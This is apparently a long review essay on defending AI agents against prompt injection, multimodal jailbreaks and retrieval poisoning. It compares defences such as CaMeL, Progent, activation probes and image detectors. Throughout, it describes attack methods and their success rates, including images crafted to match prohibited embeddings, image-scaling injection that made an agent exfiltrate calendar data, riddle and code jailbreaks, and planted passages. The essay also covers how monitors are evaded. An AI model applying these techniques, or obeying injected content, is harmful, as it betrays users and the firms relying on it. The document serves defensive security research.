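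A typed question can handle some of these tasks, as with the meeting request. For others, designers usually have the system ask the user for approval. Willison expected in 2023 that people would soon click "OK" to everything, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges the same problem. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks of this kind the deepest open problem for the approach, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

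Restricting actions also does not prevent harm done by text alone. If a supplier's letter misleads the isolated model, the employee will read a misleading summary. CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude such cases.

Supporters can answer that these failures mark the limit of what is safe to automate. Willison presented his pattern as a way to find the "safe subset" of assistants that developers could build while prompt injection remained unsolved. On this view, an agent that refuses to carry out instructions found in a stranger's file is working as intended, though a firm that bought the agent to process such files will disagree.

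### Who writes the rules

The CaMeL paper also concedes that someone has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is "deeply nervous" about ordinary users doing this.

Even the invoice policy is awkward. Once the software has used a supplier code to look up an account, the account has two origins, the supplier file that contains it and the photograph that selected it. A rule against anything the photograph influenced blocks every invoice, but a rule that accepts any account in the supplier file lets payments go to the wrong supplier. The labels can also be wrong from the start, for instance if the system trusts the photograph because it came from the employee. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

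The burden of writing policies grows with the variety of tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, because it would have needed extensive new policies. In AgentDyn's own earlier test, CaMeL allowed no successful attacks but completed no tasks.

One reply is to have a language model write the policies, as Progent does, and have a simple program enforce them on each tool call. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, Progent lowered task completion by only 3.5 percentage points on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn completion fell from 47% to 7%. Another reply is to restrict less. ROPE tracks only the origin of sensitive values in a call, such as a payee, and blocks the call if they come from untrusted content. On AgentDyn, the same model with ROPE completed 43% of tasks, and 2.9% of attacks got through. This is the most encouraging answer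 to the objection so far, although four of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also built ROPE.

### Tests by attackers who adapt

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues compared seven designs that put enforcement outside the model, including the two-model pattern, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. They found that most rely on fixed rules for the final decision, and that some can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it. The designs protected less well against leaks than against harmful actions. Their main criticism was that developers had tested the designs almost entirely on attacks that predated the defences. The same method had made a dozen earlier defences look strong, until adaptive attackers broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

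They then tested Progent themselves, with a small open model as the agent. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack aimed at the language model that writes Progent's policies did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The team warned that they had tried only one handmade attack of this kind, and that disguising it may have made it less persuasive to the agent. Progent also reduced task completion under attack from 45% to about 26% and required roughly 15 times as many model calls.

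Ma and colleagues ran a larger test that included CaMeL. Their attacker is a language model that rewrites the planted text over six rounds, with only the number of successful attempts as feedback. The table gives their results on AgentDojo.

| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
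| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded against CaMeL about as often as a fixed attack did, but adapting raised the success rate against one detector from zero to 28%. The few successful attacks on CaMeL were all in travel tasks, where Costa and colleagues had found that AgentDojo sometimes counts harmless outcomes as successful attacks, so the true success rate may be lower.

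This answers part of the June criticism. The attacker did not know which defence it faced and did not try to exploit the leaks CaMeL's designers had described. Nobody has yet reported a test of CaMeL against an attacker who knows its policies and looks for harm those policies permit, such as the inflated invoice.

The loss of useful work is harder to dismiss. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, calls this loss comparatively modest, and the CaMeL designers' own figures support that. But in tests by Ma and colleagues, CaMeL lowered task completion by 25 to 51 percentage points. The kind of task seems to matter as much as the model. With GPT-5.4-mini, CaMeL completed 70% of travel tasks, as many as the undefended agent, but completion of Slack tasks fell from 95% to 43%. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all of these attacks, so CaMeL lowered the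 attack success rate by only 1.3 points, while task completion fell by 30. A firm might still accept that loss for payments, given how far repeated attempts raised the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5, but would hardly accept it for drafting emails.

The protection may also depend on how neatly an agent's actions divide into calls and values. *INFUSE* (2026) tested versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted to agents that type commands into a terminal. Neither clearly reduced attack success across five models. The finding applies only to those adaptations, but it is consistent with the point in *Tether* that terminal commands lack the structure that reference monitors rely on.

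## The case for testing whole systems or reading inside components

Monitors and typed channels both act on what passes between components, and some researchers think that is the wrong place to look. Those who borrow from aircraft safety argue that many faults appear only when the complete system runs. Others, who study the internals of models, argue that a message does harm only if the receiving component acts on it, so the best evidence is inside that component.

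### Faults of integration

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killed 346 people soon after take-off. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, count integration failures among the main causes. Updated control software went into service without adequate review, and pilots had no training to counter the errors it could produce. Such accidents are rare in aerospace, which has audited the integration of parts since the 1960s. Auditors must be independent, follow a written standard, and test for each fault at the level where it occurs, so they must test the whole system for faults that occur at that level.

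AI developers mostly test models. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. In the invoice example, separate tests could show that the model reads pictures well, that the subagent adds correctly and that the payment tool pays the account it is given. The assistant could still pay a forger even if all three results were true, and researchers have proved that parts that are safe on their own can form an unsafe whole.

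To find out who audits integration in AI, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents, nearly all from database searches in November 2024, and kept 58. They found three kinds of place where such audits happen, which they illustrate with a hospital:

- between components of one system, such as whether patient records arrive at a diagnostic model in the right format
- between a system and its surroundings, such as how physicians use its recommendations when deciding whom to treat first
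- between AI systems, such as how one model's summaries of patient records affect another model that predicts risk

Checking how the records arrive is an interface audit, so this group objects more to testing components one at a time than to auditing interfaces. But monitoring a data channel would not show that physicians had stopped questioning the recommendations.

In practice, audits fall well short of this principle. Of the documents, 65.5% proposed an audit instead of applying an existing method, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Only about a tenth assessed whether the connected parts were compatible. One audit of melanoma-classification software was described as covering the system but measured only the model. The searches predate most current work on agents, so practice may have improved.

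### Test results that do not chain

A firm that cannot test the whole system may try to work out its reliability from tests of the parts. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this often fails even when every test is sound. He writes the principle as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Here C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, such as "this benchmark score predicts good drafts" and "review removes the errors in drafts". "Warr" means that the evidence is good enough for the intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference. Having good enough evidence for each inference does not mean having good enough evidence for the combined one.

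Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. If the tool omits a decisive case on 20% of requests and the lawyers do not search for missing cases, a fifth of the reviewed memos will still be defective, even though both figures are accurate. In a similar real example, companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but Reynolds cites a later test that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

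Reynolds would first ask whether the result of one test is really the starting point of the next. He compares the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In the invoice example, suppose the model's developer reports that it reads the total correctly on 98% of invoices, and the firm finds that its subagent catches 95% of wrong totals. Multiplying the two error rates suggests one wrong total in a thousand payments. A comparison of the two tests might look like this:

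| | Developer's reading test | Firm's checking test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The model alone | The subagent with the firm's records |
| Population | Flat scans from a public collection | The firm's old invoices, with errors typed in by staff |
| Conditions | One question about each picture | Figures supplied as text |
| Outcome | A misread total | A sum that does not add up |
| Period | March, earlier version | October, current version |

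Every row has a gap that needs separate evidence. For example, errors typed in by staff may be easier to catch than a real misreading of a crumpled receipt. Neither test covered the account number, which the forger changes.

Even if all five rows matched, the multiplication could be wrong. Let B be a model's benchmark score, D whether it misreads a total, and Z whether a wrong total survives the check. Then

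P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum runs over the possible values d of D. The checking test gives only P(Z | D), the chance that an error survives, averaged over all models. That is enough only if the benchmark score carries no further information about which errors survive.

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 invoices. The weaker one misreads 100 totals, but the subagent catches 95 of these errors because the total doesn't match the sum of the items. The stronger one misreads only 20 totals, but in 15 cases it also misreads the items so that they add up to the wrong total, and the subagent catches only the other five. Across both models, the subagent catches 83% of errors. At that rate, about three of the stronger model's errors would survive, but 15 do, three times as many as for the weaker model.

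Reynolds also asks whether the tests share data or related models, because tests that do provide less independent evidence than they seem to. He argues that it is often better to replace the chain with a direct test. Here, that would mean running the complete assistant on a sample of the firm's own invoices and counting the wrong payments.

A direct test avoids the gaps but has its own limits. If 200 payments go through without an error, the firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, which is high for payments. The result also applies only to invoices like those in the sample, and an adaptive attacker will send different ones.

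### One sentence in memory

Some influences show up only when researchers compare many runs of a system with and without a change to one part. Hagar built a tool called TRACE for such comparisons (*From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, 2026). A researcher specifies an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory, changes one of them, and repeats the runs often enough to separate the effect from chance.

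Hagar asked six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten search results. Only the memory differed, and it was either empty or held one short note about the user. Over 3,000 trials, a note that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

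Another note said that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. The note raised the share of answers citing an article with false or conspiratorial claims by an average of 6.3 percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5's share rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article.

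A monitor would have had little reason to stop a note about someone's reading habits. The bias can be seen only by comparing two sets of runs, not in any single message. Similarly, a remembered note that the manager values prompt payment might make the office assistant less careful with invoices, and only a comparison with runs that lack the note would reveal this. Hagar used an open harness, so these effects may be larger or smaller in commercial products.

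### How the receiver takes a message

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise an old chat in which someone wrote "pay this today". The sentence is dangerous only if the assistant treats it as an order rather than as part of the chat. A monitor that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked for the difference in a model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it reads. Their method, which they named TaskTracker, records the activations at the last token twice, once after the model has read the user's request and again after it has also read the outside document. It then subtracts the first set from the second:

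change = activations(request + document) − activations(request)

A small classifier, called a probe, uses this change to predict whether the model has drifted from its task. The team trained the probe on documents with harmless extra tasks inserted and tested it on attacks that were not in the training data. The probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models. Similar detectors exist for images.

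One of their experiments directly supports looking inside components. They had Mixtral 8x7B summarise real chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions, and measured how far its activations shifted. The average shift was 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with injected tasks. For the conversations, it was 1.15 when the model was told only that the text was a conversation, but 0.54 when it was also told firmly to ignore any instructions in it. The conversations were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the model treated them.

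However, the probe does not show whether the model will carry out the injected task. Abdelnabi and colleagues found comparable movement whether or not the model did.

Later work extended the method to agents that take many steps. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open models, with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The probes' AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and system instructions that were all absent from training.

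The agents often obeyed injections that the probe could detect in their activations, so Dong and colleagues used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for the larger Qwen3.5-27B.

High AUROCs for prompt-injection probes can be misleading. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed that a classifier with no access to the model could score between 0.91 and 0.98 on the usual test. It used seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the latest tool result. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable moments and make the text longer. They credit *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) with an earlier warning about an agent that works from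 screenshots, where features like these alone gave a perfect score.

They then tested ordinary probes on six models with harder harmless cases. The probes flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins" (the same moments in the same tasks, without the injection) and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data lowered these rates to 17% and 11%.

They also set a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool results in the training applications. In those applications, the improved probe caught 95% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, and the ordinary one caught 79%. Most of that gain came from a better way of fitting the classifier, and the new data mainly reduced false alarms. In unfamiliar applications, the improved probe caught 82% and the ordinary one 80%.

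Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple classifier on the words of the latest tool result. It separated attacks from clean twins at least as well as the improved probe did. In unfamiliar applications, the classifier caught 38% of successful attacks with the old threshold, while the probe caught 82%. When they reset both thresholds on the new application's normal traffic, the classifier caught 87% and the probe 74%. Reading activations thus helped most when a firm had not yet adjusted its monitor to a new application. The probe was also better at catching attacks written as plain text.

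None of these tests establishes how well probes work against an attacker who targets them. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they fooled the agent, and their probes still scored 0.992 or more on two models, but the rewriting was not aimed at the probes. Kale and Vishwanath cite work in which attackers found inputs that made a model's activations look harmless, but they did not test their own probe against such attacks.

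### Answers drawn from poisoned text

Retrieval poisoning is harder to catch with a monitor that looks for instructions, because a planted document may contain only a false statement. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) tried to detect such a document by its effect on the model that writes the answer, as when a planted text leads the model to name Fuji as the highest mountain. They recorded activations across all layers at the last token before the answer and trained a network to place correct and poisoned cases far apart. They then gave each new case the label of the nearest known example. The method detected about 98% of poisoned answers, with a false positive rate close to 1%, on models including GPT2-XL, Llama3-8B and Llama2-13B.

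The result did not hold up well on harder questions. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, retested RevPRAG on questions that require facts from several documents, with two of five documents poisoned, and its AUROC was only 0.71 to 0.75. One possible reason is that Tan and colleagues had planted five poisoned texts for each question in a system that retrieved five, which probably made the poisoning easier to detect.

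Ren and colleagues' own method, D-SCAN, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each word of an answer draws on each part of the input. It adds up the attention each document receives, adjusts for the document's length and converts the results into shares w₁ to w₅. One of its main signals is their entropy, which in bits is

H = −Σ wₖ log₂ wₖ

If attention is split equally among five documents, the entropy is 2.32 bits. If one document takes 80% and the others 5% each, it falls to 1.12. Poisoned documents tended to draw more attention and so lower the entropy. D-SCAN combined several such measures and reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 with ten generated answers per question to compare, and 0.80 to 0.88 with one. It also worked when the poisoned documents failed to change the answer. Ren and colleagues found that a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.79 to 0.85 as a detector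 without special training, which was better than RevPRAG. Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Through the Stealth Lens* why poisoning should leave such a mark. A few poisoned passages can determine the answer only if they influence the model more than the other retrieved passages do. Their filter removes passages that receive unusually high attention, and it improved accuracy by up to about 20% over other defences. Attacks designed to hide the mark still succeeded up to 35% of the time. Yu and colleagues call both RevPRAG and this filter fragile against adaptive attackers, although coordinated documents also defeated their own defence in most attempts.

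The argument requires that most passages be sound and that at least two support the right answer. But a firm may have only one document about a supplier. Even if nobody had tampered with the passages, the answer would then rely heavily on that document, and the attention would look much as it does during an attack.

### Finding the fault and getting access

Supporters of monitoring can reply that a failed test of the whole assistant shows that it paid the wrong account but not which component caused the error. The two coding runs that Wang and colleagues compared both scored zero, and only the traces showed how differently the agents had failed. Hagar makes a similar criticism of benchmarks that treat an agent as a single unit. TRACE can attribute an effect to a component because it changes components separately, and it records every tool call and model request. A firm that wants to repair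 faults as well as find them will need such records.

Firms usually lack the access needed to read activations in rented models and other companies' subagents. The problem extends to audits generally, since only about a quarter of those that Davis and colleagues reviewed discussed outside vendors' involvement. They point out that auditors in other fields, such as medical devices, get full access, so law or contracts could change this. Providers can also run activation probes themselves. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic uses them on tool results in many of its products.

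A firm without access to its model's internals could use a small open model as a stand-in. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B process the records of other models' runs, and a probe on its activations detected injections about as well as probes on the models that produced the runs. Choudhary and colleagues also used an open model to supply attention scores for closed ones. But a stand-in receives only the text that crossed the interface, so it is another monitor on the channel. Its success also weakens the original reason for looking inside the receiver. If a different model's activations work as well, the probe is mostly detecting something in the text, and the firm still does not know whether its own assistant will follow the injected instructions.

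## Can a check recognise an attack? Images and sound

A stand-in model can monitor text because it receives the same words as the firm's own assistant. But each system converts pictures and recordings into numbers in its own way, over several steps, so whoever adds a monitor has to decide which version of the invoice it should examine.

### From pixels to an answer

In the usual design, four steps lead from a photograph x to an answer Y:

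| Step | Formula | Where the part usually comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | x′ = R(x) | A general image-processing library |
| Encoder | Z = E(x′) | Another developer, who has published it |
| Projector | H = P(Z) | The developer of the multimodal model |
| Language model | Y = F(H, T) | A text model, sometimes trained further on images |

R resizes the photograph, Z holds the encoder's embeddings, H holds the visual tokens, and T holds the tokens of the user's text. The projector P may just multiply each embedding by a matrix of weights. Another common design, the Q-Former, condenses the whole picture into 32 lists of numbers.

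F receives only H, so it cannot tell apart two pictures that produce the same H, however different they look to a person.

Reusing encoders makes this a weak point. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions, is free to download, and developers usually leave its weights unchanged when they build it into a larger system. Anyone with a copy can calculate the embeddings a picture will produce inside someone else's product. An attacker can then alter a harmless-looking picture until its embeddings resemble those of a completely different one, without access to the language model.

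### Attacks on the encoder and the projector

*Jailbreak in Pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) showed that an attacker with access only to a model's image encoder can get harmful answers from the model. The attack combined a harmless-looking picture, whose embedding matched that of a prohibited one, with a vague question that was harmless by itself. Across eight kinds of prohibited content, the most effective pictures got a harmful answer in 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. LLaMA-Adapter V2 was worse at understanding images, so its lower figure doesn't show that it was safer.

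Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded when the team aimed at the embedding of a written phrase rather than a picture. CLIP places text and image embeddings in separate regions, and Shayegani and colleagues suspect that a picture whose embedding is pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the language model has learned to interpret. If so, a successful attack has to land among the embeddings of ordinary pictures, where a monitor that looks for outliers is least likely to flag it.

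A second experiment was closer to the forged invoice, because the user was innocent and the picture came from someone else. The user asked for help with a cover letter, a shopping message or an email requesting a day off. The picture's hidden content appeared in LLaVA's reply in 81% of attempts and in LLaMA-Adapter's in 42%.

In *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (August 2025), Cao, Li and colleagues extended the approach to the projector. They prepared pictures to make a model describe a chosen scene that was not in the picture, using a public encoder and a partly trained Q-Former. They then tested the pictures on five open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The attack worked for 87% of pictures on BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, 75% on InstructBLIP, 52% on LLaVA and 40% on LLaVA-NeXT. The last two have no Q-Former, so the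 attack carried over to a kind of projector it had not been prepared on. It beat the best earlier method on every model, by 2 to 13 percentage points.

The attackers also tried to change a single detail, such as the colour of a coat, and leave the rest of the scene intact. A forger would want this kind of control, since an assistant will not pay an invoice that it mistakes for something else. On the open models, the more careful version of the attack changed the detail in 52% to 86% of cases, and the models still answered 74% to 86% of unrelated questions correctly. On commercial models the best results were much lower, at 16.6% for GPT-4 and 10.6% for Gemini 2.5. This is probably partly because the attackers used the same encoder as the target for each open model, which they could not do for the commercial ones.

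In August 2026, Zini, Addad and Kapusta also attacked the encoder, testing four small open models in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. When any wrong description counted as a success, their attack worked on 93% to 99.8% of pictures, even with the smallest alteration they tried. When the model had to give a description they had chosen, the smallest alteration worked on between 2% of pictures for Phi-3.5-Vision and 41% for Granite-Vision, and larger alterations raised the highest rate only to 47%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack took about 100 seconds per picture, while a method that worked through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

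An attacker who knows the encoder can almost certainly make the assistant misread a document, which is enough for sabotage, but theft requires the assistant to read a particular account number. Zini and colleagues paired their pictures at random, so an attack might have to make a picture of a dog in a meadow pass for one of a bedside lamp. A forger starts closer to the target, because invoices look alike, but has to get every digit right. Experiments with everyday scenes give little idea of how often such a forgery would work. Zini and colleagues also leave open whether pictures made to fool one type of model would fool another.

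One defence is to clean the picture before it reaches the encoder. Cao and colleagues found that JPEG compression cut the success rate of their single-detail attack to between 10% and 22% on the open models. The strongest cleaning method, which rebuilds the picture with an image generator, cut it to between 6% and 10%. Cleaning works without recognising an attack, so it belongs with the restrictions on channels. But Cao and colleagues do not describe adapting their attack to the cleaning, and an attacker who did so might succeed more often.

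### When the user and the model receive different pictures

An attacker can exploit the first step of the path, where software shrinks the image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 report by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but display written instructions once shrunk. A 12-megapixel image reduced to LLaVA-1.5's 336 × 336 pixels keeps less than 1% of its pixels, and an attacker who knows the shrinking method can influence what remains.

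In the firm's main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The program showed no preview, and a connected service was set to approve every tool call automatically. The agent followed the instructions in the reduced picture and sent the user's calendar data to an outside address. The attack also worked on Gemini's website and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark assistant, and Vertex AI Studio, where the screen showed the full-size picture while the model received the reduced one. The report gives no success rates, so it shows only that these products were vulnerable.

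A monitor that examined the uploaded file would have passed it, and so would an attentive employee, because the instructions were not yet legible. A check can run every time, as Anderson's panel required, and still miss the attack, so it also has to examine exactly the version of the data that the next component receives. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image the model will receive whenever software transforms it. The firm considers it a stronger defence to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive tool call.

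The rule is hard to apply to the whole path. The reduced picture x′ is the last version a person can inspect, and checking it would have exposed the hidden instructions. But the language model consumes H, and the attacks on encoders exploit the fact that x′ can look harmless when H does not represent what a person sees. Checking H would meet the rule, but no person can read H.

### Requests that a model refuses in text

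A monitor would matter less if the language model itself recognised harmful requests in any medium. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful text, and researchers have tested in several studies whether this training carries over to other media. Shayegani and colleagues found an early sign in 2023 that it might not. Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed instructions written inside an image, although it often ended the conversation when someone typed the same instructions.

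Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text*, gave seven models 1,900 harmful requests as text, images or speech. The models refused nearly all the text requests. Two Llama 4 models answered up to 89% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards when part of the request was in images. The highest rates for GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V were between 17% and 24%.

Speech gave similar results for the same category. Requests read aloud by a plain computer voice succeeded in 19% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% for the audio version of GPT-4o. Simple changes to the sound that left the words intelligible raised the rate to 74% for the GPT-4o version and 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For general harmful content, most altered recordings succeeded less than 10% of the time, so the weakness was concentrated in specialised subjects. A single language model judged the answers.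 Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products.

*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tests matched versions of several attacks in both media, on six leading models. One attack writes the request in an invented code, and another hides its key terms in riddles. The table gives the percentage of requests for which at least one attempt produced a usable harmful answer.

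| Model | Code, as text | Code, as images | Riddles, as text | Riddles, as images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 24.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 97.5 | 67.9 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 | 14.5 | Not reported | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 86.2 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 | 87.4 | 62.3 | 38.4 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly four times as vulnerable to the code in images as in text, but the other models differed by at most about eight points between the two. By contrast, the riddles worked better as text on every model that received both versions. But the models also misunderstood the picture riddles more often, so they may answer more of these requests as they get better at interpreting images. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically extend to images. Their figures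 support this for some models and attacks, and also show that a firm can't predict the result for one medium from a test in the other.

They found that checking the output is a partial remedy, because the harmful answer comes out as text whatever medium carries the request. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters, reading only the answers, flagged most of the successful attacks that used the picture code and rarely flagged a refusal. The check on the payment call works on the same principle. Checking the output this way doesn't catch an answer that looks normal but is wrong, such as a misread total.

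### Detectors at three points on the path

Some researchers have built detectors specifically for images, and their designs differ in which version of the picture they examine.

SelfGuard stands in front of the model. Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGuard*, published in November 2026, pass the picture and the user's text through a separate copy of CLIP and compute a score

E = αS₁ + βS₂ + γS₃

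S₁ measures whether the picture and the text fit together, S₂ whether the format looks manipulated, and S₃ whether either resembles an entry in a list of harmful concepts. The weights α, β and γ are learned in training, and the detector flags any pair whose score exceeds a threshold. Scoring the pair is sensible because Shayegani's attack combined a picture and a question that each seemed harmless. Jing and colleagues trained the detector without any real attacks, using harmless pairs and deliberately perturbed versions of them.

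SelfGuard reached an AUROC of 0.975 across three collections of jailbreaks. The team then tested it on harmless but unusual inputs, such as long questions and requests that followed a template. In this test, it caught 99% of attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless inputs, compared with 27% to 40% for the other detectors. That rate could still be a problem for an accounts department, which routinely sends requests that follow a template. Jing and colleagues leave attackers who adapt both the picture and the text to the detector for future work. Such attackers could start with SelfGuard's encoder, which is public and is the same one that the attacks above exploit.

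The next detector examines the encoder's output. In October 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, proposed comparing a picture's embedding z with the embeddings of 70 general phrases about animals, vehicles, food and the like. If the rows of a matrix M hold the phrases, the result is a list of 70 similarities,

s = Mz

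An altered picture may match one phrase convincingly but produce an odd pattern of matches across all the phrases, or a pattern that changes sharply after a slight blur or shift. The method summarises these properties in 43 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the picture as an attack or not.

On fixed attacks, the AUROC was at least 0.90 for every combination of model and image collection, even for kinds of attack absent from training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then tested attacks adapted to the detector. The average AUROC fell to 0.79 on one collection and 0.84 on another, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for four older detectors. A detector at that level might help an auditor choose pictures to review, but it is far too weak to control which payments go through.

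Their tests also used CLIP to classify small pictures, with no language model attached. The detector scores a single embedding for the whole picture, whereas the language model in LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 visual tokens. The detector therefore checks something closer to the next component's input than SelfGuard does, but not the exact input.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, moved past the interface and into the language model. Like the probes for text models, their method reads activations. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates the probability that the model is treating the input as unsafe, which gives a list S with one entry per layer. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct such lists for harmless inputs only. When it receives a new list, its reconstruction Ŝ should be close to S if the input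 is harmless, and the size of the error,

δ = ‖Ŝ − S‖²

serves as the score. The idea is that attackers shape their inputs to change the final answer and leave traces of the unsafe request in the middle layers.

The detector had seen no attacks in training, but its average AUROC over five attacks was 0.9999 on each of three models. With a different set of harmless inputs, the average fell to between 0.97 and 0.98, and the worst combination of model and attack scored 0.89. The near-perfect score partly reflected an easy set of harmless inputs, much as Kale and Vishwanath found for text. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover attackers who deliberately manipulate the activations.

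Each detector tests for fairly specific signs of an attack, which a forgery may not show. A clean photograph of an invoice with the wrong account number printed on it contains no altered pixels, no prohibited subject and no mismatch with the request to pay. To recognise the forgery, the firm needs to check the account number against its supplier records.

### Models trained on all media together

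The path in four steps describes systems that developers assemble from separate parts. A developer can instead train one network on text, images and sound from the start. The encoder and projector may then disappear as separate components, and H becomes one internal layer among many. Attackers would have no separate encoder to download and practise on, which should make attacks harder. But outside auditors would also have no interface to inspect where one part passes numbers to another, and only the developer could examine what happens between the pixels and the answer.

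Another design would keep the interface but narrow it. If the system had to convert each square of a picture into one entry from a fixed list of 8,192, each entry would carry at most 13 bits, compared with 65,536 bits for a visual token in the earlier example. People still could not read the entries, but an attacker would have far fewer messages to choose from.

Joint training alone does not seem to solve the safety problem. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024 as a single network trained on text, images and sound, yet its audio version answered a quarter of the hazardous requests that a computer voice read to it.

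### A test at the projector

Testing an adaptive attack on a monitor that scores H itself, exactly what the language model receives, could considerably narrow the disagreement over images. The attacker would know the encoder, the projector and the monitor, and would need a single picture that makes the assistant name the attacker's account while keeping the monitor's score below its threshold.

There are reasons to expect either outcome. H can hold far more information than the photograph contains, so many different versions of H may lead to the same payment, and some of them may look ordinary to the monitor. But the attacker controls only the pixels. Zini and colleagues failed to produce their chosen description in more than half of cases even with no monitor to evade, and having to evade one as well would make the task harder.

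To be useful to a firm, the test should use real documents and set the threshold so that the monitor flags no more than, say, 1% of ordinary invoices. The results should give the attacker's success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts, with separate figures for an attacker who has to guess which encoder the system uses. Recordings and the embeddings that agents pass to one another need the same test. If the attacker still succeeds often, a firm would do better to focus on checking the payment call.

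## Can a check recognise an attack? Retrieved documents

Retrieved documents ought to be easier to check than pictures, because a monitor or a person can read exactly the text that the language model will read. But a planted document may be false even if it is fluent, relevant and free of instructions.

### How a planted document changes an answer

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant how many days the firm has to pay a supplier. Systems that answer from documents, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, usually handle such a question in three steps. An encoder turns the question Q into an embedding. The retriever compares it with the stored embedding of every passage T in the firm's files and gives each passage a score,

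S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

where f and g are the encoders for questions and passages, and Sim measures how closely two embeddings match. The software then hands the k passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, to the language model together with the question.

Those k passages are a chokepoint, since nothing else in the files can influence the answer. But none of the three steps tests whether a passage is true. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to exploit this gap to control the answers to chosen questions. They showed that a planted text must meet two conditions. The retriever must fetch it, so its embedding must be close to the question's, and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it.

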